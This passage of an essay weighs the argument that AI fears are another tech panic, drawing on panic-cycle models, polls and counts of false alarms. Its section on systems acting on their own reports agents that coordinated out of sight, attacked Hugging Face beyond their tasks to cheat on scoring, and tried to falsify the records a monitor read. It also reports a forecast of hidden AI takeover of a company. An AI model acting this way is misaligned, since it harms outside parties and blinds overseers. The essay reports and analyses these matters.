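A third argument is that even if the fear is justified, it will pass, and politicians should wait until it does before they legislate. Politicians respond to whatever harm frightens voters most, and laws written at the height of fear tend to be broad, clumsy and hard to remove.

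Weiss-Blatt and colleagues give the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and the Patriot Act after the September 11, 2001 attacks as examples of measures and laws produced by "peak fears". Neither concerned a new technology, but the Patriot Act shows that their argument doesn't require the threat to be imaginary, because terrorism was a real threat and they still think the law was bad. Their closest parallel to AI is nuclear power. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons spread to reactors and held back a cheap source of energy for decades.

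Weiss-Blatt added two AI examples in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year. Gabriele Mazzini, lead author of the European Union's AI Act, said after its adoption that the regulatory bar was perhaps too high. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California case fits the argument less well because the ordinary political process stopped the bill while the alarm was still recent.

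The advice varies in strength. Grady and Castro want governments to pause any new laws aimed directly at generative AI until the last stage of the panic cycle, though they accept laws against actual harms where necessary. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), the press release for their report, repeated the call for a pause. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues ask only that policy deal with actual rather than hypothetical harms. Thierer would allow experimentation unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. In legal scholarship, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thierer to support the view that the instinct to legislate usually "outruns its justification".

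The case for restraint in regulating AI can also be made without citing past panics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues against restrictions based on anticipated harms but accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted. This argument requires weighing the drawbacks of particular policies, which is harder than citing the panic over comic books but more useful to a legislator. A rule of waiting for actual harm faces Collingridge's dilemma, because the technology may be difficult to change by the time the harm is visible.

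### Two cycles with different endings

Grady and Castro's cycle begins with "Trusting Beginnings", when few people know the technology. In "Rising Panic", campaigners, threatened industries, journalists and politicians amplify one another's fears until the panic reaches the "height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" follows as people use the technology and see its benefits. In "Moving On", the old fears look ridiculous and the alarmists turn to a newer technology.

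Both cycles end when a new technology replaces the old one as the public's worry. In Grady and Castro's account, the public has learned by then that its fears were exaggerated, but in Orben's it usually hasn't.

Grady and Castro write that the alarmists' rhetoric "inevitably proves false" and that the "tech apocalypse never arrives". Their cycle therefore has no place for a technology whose critics were right. Anyone who puts AI in it has already assumed that the fears are wrong, and can't then use the cycle to show it. Orben's model describes how people behave, and would look the same whether or not the technology was harmful.

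The two accounts also lead to opposite advice about whether to wait. Waiting makes sense if time brings the public closer to the truth, but in Orben's account time mainly lets the technology become entrenched.

Judging by Grady and Castro's own cases, the wait could be very long. Alarm about film lasted from at least 1907, when Denmark's justice minister warned police chiefs about corrupting pictures, until around Samuel's speech in 1932. Alarm about recorded sound lasted from the early 1900s to the 1940s, and alarm about printed books lasted most of a century. Even the shortest of these periods, the roughly 25 years for film, would postpone laws on generative AI until 2048 if counted from 2023.

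### What the polls show

In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the "Rising Panic" stage, close to the peak, and expected fear to decline as people became familiar with it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also expected the hysteria to calm down eventually. By the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that AI panic had "reached a peak and then fell down".

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a 2023 Monmouth University poll in which 56% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. In a Reuters poll that May, 61% thought AI threatened humanity's future. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 54% said AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% said it would benefit humanity.

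Polls from autumn 2026 show no less concern. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026). AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026).

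The pollsters asked different questions, so the rise from 56% to 73% is not an exact measurement. Fear could also have dipped in 2024 and recovered. But the public has had almost four years to get used to chatbots, and there is no sign of the decline that familiarity was supposed to bring. Weiss-Blatt's 2024 peak may have been in media coverage or in campaigners' influence on politicians, but it was not a lasting peak in public worry.

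Supporters of the cycle still use the model but have changed its timing. In The Ripon Forum in early 2026, ITIF's Robert Atkinson still described AI as being in a tech panic cycle, with the inflated expectations now mostly about how bad things will get. He can defend this because Grady and Castro never said how many years each stage would last. But a forecast without a deadline is almost impossible to refute, and legislators can't tell from it when the pause should end.

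The polls are evidence against the timing that Grady and Castro led readers to expect, and to some extent against their idea that fear fades as people become familiar with a technology. They don't show that the fear is correct, since Americans could stay frightened of a harmless technology for decades. Americans could also lose interest in a technology that is dangerous.

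## Replies to the argument from past panics

Anyone who uses past panics as evidence about AI has to explain why mistaken fears about coffee or comic books are relevant to a different technology, and most replies dispute that relevance.

### One false alarm proves little

In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to a social media thread that compared fears of AI to past fears of coffee, a comparison LeCun also makes. His basic objection is that some things people feared never happened and others did, so one false alarm doesn't show whether the fears about AI will come true. He found this so obvious that he looked for a better reading of the argument.

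If the argument from past panics is that most technologies turn out well, overpopulation and global cooling are poor examples, because they aren't technologies, yet people who use the argument cite them too. If the argument is that prophecies of doom always fail, it overlooks that the prophets of overpopulation predicted mass death rather than the end of humanity, and mass death has sometimes come, as in the Second World War. If the coffee story shows only that worried people can be wrong, it refutes only people who are certain of disaster.

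Alexander discusses two other readings at greater length. The story might remind people of a long list of false alarms. But people have also worried too little about some dangers, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, and he thinks nobody has shown that the list of false alarms is longer. Alternatively, the story might be one small piece of evidence among many. It would then count for a little if someone had picked it at random from all past fears, and for almost nothing if someone had chosen it because the fear proved unfounded.

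He concedes that his own side sometimes argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one. The story shows that experts can wrongly call something impossible, but not that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is possible.

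Skeptics can argue from frequencies instead of a single example. They might say that few technologies prove disastrous and people panic over nearly all of them, so a panic is very weak evidence that a technology will be disastrous.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of new technologies are dangerous, and that people panic over all the dangerous ones and 95% of the harmless ones. Out of 2,000 technologies, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are harmless. People panic over all 100 dangerous ones and 1,805 of the harmless ones. Someone who knows only that a technology caused a panic should therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 100 in 1,905, or about 5.2%, which is hardly more than the original 5%.

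The skeptics are right that panic would be almost no evidence of danger, but it would not be evidence of safety either, since the estimate rose slightly. The estimate would fall only if people panicked more often over harmless technologies than over dangerous ones. That is possible, given how calmly people took up cigarettes, but the effect would be small. If people panicked over 80% of dangerous technologies and 95% of harmless ones, the estimate would be about 4.2%.

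The result also depends on the assumption that people panic over almost everything. The telephone's arrival, which caused little alarm, is evidence against this. If people panicked over only a fifth of harmless technologies and all the dangerous ones, a panic would raise the estimated chance that a technology is dangerous from 5% to about 21%. In the skeptics' version, the result depends almost entirely on the initial 5%, which doesn't come from the history of panics. Even a 5% chance would be alarming if the danger were human extinction.

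### How often past warnings came true

Another reply, made by the pseudonymous blogger algon33 in *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025), is that many of the old warnings came true by the standards of the people who gave them. Machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses bred revolutionaries. Writing weakened the habit of memorizing long poems, as Socrates feared, and divorce became more common after the law made it easier. People are now untroubled by these outcomes partly because they no longer share the values of those who dreaded them.

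The post has weaknesses, some of which its author admits. Many warnings were vague, much of the predicted ruin never happened, and algon33 thinks most of the changes were worth it. The post gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Commenters objected that anyone can pick examples to support either side, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could show whether people overestimate new threats. One added that warnings of moral decline are a poor guide for judging warnings of extinction.

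It is hard to tell whether some past fears were false alarms or real dangers that people averted. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits, and little went wrong when the year changed. Skeptics question whether the repairs were needed, because countries that did less also escaped serious trouble. But those countries may have used software that others had already repaired, or had fewer computers at risk.

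Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other writers had presented as needless regulation, many of them from a few books critical of health scares. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later research showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk wasn't there. They looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at national ones, and then at journal articles, and found that only four of the cases met both conditions.

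| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain; second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones; chemicals in cosmetics |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer; the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
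| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin; food irradiation; swine flu in 1976; southern corn leaf blight |

This is strong evidence that critics of regulation have been careless with their examples, but it doesn't mean that only 4 fears in 88 are baseless. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. The 32 unsettled cases may include many harmless products. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and their chapter appeared in a European Environment Agency report that broadly favored precaution.

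False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials suspended the program after reports of 107 cases of a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. By then, about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found a more even split among 31 public controversies over health and technology between 1948 and 1971. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. The two counts sometimes differ. Hansen and Tickner list the 1959 scare over herbicide on cranberries as unsettled, while Resources calls it false.

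Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The amount of hype was unrelated to whether a warning was true. That supports the skeptics' view that loud alarm is poor evidence, but it also means they can't dismiss a warning because the press exaggerated it.

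At least for health hazards, both counts contradict Grady and Castro's claim that alarmists always turn out to be wrong. The counts are less useful for judging fears about novels or television, and none of the cases involved a machine that might escape human control.

### Choosing the reference class

Conclusions about AI drawn from past cases depend mostly on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. A skeptic who compares AI with comic books reaches a reassuring conclusion, while a worried person who compares it with nuclear weapons reaches a frightening one.

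The feared harms of children's media would work through a child's habits and feelings. They would build up gradually, parents could intervene, and researchers could compare heavy users with light ones. Leaded petrol, the subject of a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, physically poisoned children whose parents had no practical way to avoid the fumes. Public health scientists warned about it in the 1920s, but companies went on selling it for decades. Nuclear weapons can kill millions of people within hours. An engineered pathogen could keep spreading without further help from its makers, so a single accident might be enough to cause widespread harm.

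The best way to choose among these classes is to ask how the feared harm would happen, how many people it would reach at once, and whether anybody could stop it. Newness and public alarm are much worse guides, because both harmless and dangerous technologies can be new and cause alarm. By this test, AI belongs in several classes. The fear that companion chatbots make teenagers lonely fits well with fears about children's media, where Orben's work applies. The fear that AI will help someone design a pathogen belongs with fears about pathogens. The fear that AI systems will escape human control has no close precedent.

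Skeptics can fairly object that grouping AI with nuclear weapons assumes it is dangerous, just as grouping it with coffee assumes it is safe. Physicists could calculate how much energy a bomb would release, but nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Someone worried about AI therefore can't rely on the comparison alone and has to argue from what AI systems can do.

Some skeptics instead compare fears of AI to failed predictions of apocalypse. The investor Sarah Guo said in late 2024 that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. But Victorian doctors feared that the speed and jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, not that trains would end the world, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires that had killed people. A better example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it,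 fearing that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the danger and agreed that there was none, but AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

### Why survival says little

Another problem with the class of failed apocalypses is that if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it. Every list of predicted extinctions will therefore contain only predictions that failed, however large the risks were.

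Suppose 100 planets each build a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and another 100 each build one with a 1% chance. On average, 90 planets in the first group and 99 in the second survive. Historians on all 189 would report that the disaster people had warned about never happened. A historian who didn't know which group their planet was in could be only about 52% confident that it was in the safer one.

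Past survival is still some evidence of safety, and surviving many separate dangers would be stronger evidence than surviving one. People also survive smaller disasters and can record them, so if new technologies often came close to destroying humanity, history should contain many near misses and some catastrophes that killed a large share of the population. The skeptic can reasonably be reassured by how few of these there have been, but this reassurance applies to AI only if AI resembles the technologies that people have already survived.

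### Systems that act on their own

People who say that AI is different often begin with its ability to act. Unlike a comic book, an AI agent can plan and carry out a long series of steps without further instructions. This difference was theoretical until an incident in July 2026 made it practical.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data,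 even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Because they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their actions, they also looked for ways to falsify those records, with limited success. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

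Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks such an operation could recruit newer models and gradually take over the company. One commenter suggested a milder reading, that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks and found that coordination and concealment helped.

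The milder reading is plausible but not very reassuring. People who fear losing control of AI worry that it will pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, as these agents did. They don't generally assume that it will be malicious. The incident shows that existing systems can organize in large numbers and attack an outside company without anyone asking them to.

The attack doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they could have survived a determined effort to shut them down, or seized weapons or factories. Wijk and colleagues studied mainly one week of activity. To analyze it, they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Extinction would require several further steps, and Cotra's account of those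 steps is a forecast.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Makers of dangerous products have usually denied the danger. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) gave tobacco and oil companies as examples, and expected AI researchers with similar interests to resist the idea that their work was unsafe. He also listed labels used by people who dismissed the risk, including "technopanic".

Since then many people who build AI have warned of its dangers themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety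 team at Anthropic, backed him and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, agree that this is unusual but draw the opposite conclusion. In Cohen's account of moral panics, outsiders condemn a group with little power. They argue that the loudest voices in the AI panic are the executives, scientists and investors behind the technology, who gain from it. Like Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, they see such warnings as a form of advertising, and they add that the warnings distract from present harms such as pollution from data centers and the use of people's work without permission.

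Thomas Edison is a partial precedent, since he publicly electrocuted animals to frighten people about alternating current. But he was attacking a rival's system and claimed his own was safe, whereas AI executives include their own products in their warnings.

The objection is strongest against chief executives and weaker against employees who resign or a retired scientist with nothing to sell. Luccioni and LaCroix also describe the feared AI as a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection" of ordinary software, which assumes the point in dispute. They treat the Hugging Face attack as a failure of corporate security that talk of "rogue" AI helped to excuse. OpenAI's security did fail, and that is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but weak security doesn't explain why the agents attacked once they got out.

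Warnings from people who build AI are therefore better evidence than most alarm, especially when speaking out harms the person giving the warning. They are still opinions, and their popularity is not further evidence that they are true. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg cites research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on how a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, which can happen whether or not the belief is true.

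### Harm that nobody could undo

The remaining difference is whether mistakes can be corrected. Societies usually learn to live with a technology by using it and fixing what goes wrong. If parents had been right that comics were harmful, they could have taken the comics away. Nobody could correct an error that killed everyone, or one that left AI systems in control and able to resist being switched off.

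The size of the possible disaster is a good reason to take even a fairly small probability seriously. But a large enough disaster would seem to justify almost any precaution against almost any story, and Alexander admits that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning should stop. Restrictions may also be hard to reverse, and people would die if useful medicines were delayed. The argument is most persuasive for modest measures against a danger with a plausible mechanism, and much less persuasive for stopping all AI research because of a remote possibility. Whether AI could resist correction is a technical question that can't be settled by how bad the disaster would be.

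### The charge of crying wolf

Some skeptics point to the record of AI safety advocates rather than to past panics over coffee and comics. The journalist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems that didn't end the world.

Most of the warnings that skeptics cite did not predict a catastrophe that should have happened by now. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a pause nor the statement on extinction risk that followed it gave a date for disaster. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse such as disinformation, not because it expected the model to take over. One advocate of AI safety publicly asked for examples of specific predictions of catastrophe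 that had already failed, and judged that none of the replies qualified. Most people who saw the request probably shared the advocate's views, so the search was a weak test.

Advocates of precaution have made mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed strict requirements for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, although companies had already released models above that threshold without disaster. Calling for precaution doesn't mean predicting catastrophe without it, just as buying fire insurance doesn't mean predicting a fire. But if advocates repeatedly set the threshold too low, legislators have good reason to trust their judgment less.

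Refusing to give dates protects advocates from being proved wrong, but it also makes their claims hard to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. The advocate who asked for failed predictions did accept a deadline. He or she wrote in about January 2025 that if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years, it would be fair to say that the movement had cried wolf. Grady and Castro's panic cycle also lacks dates, which makes it hard to test too.
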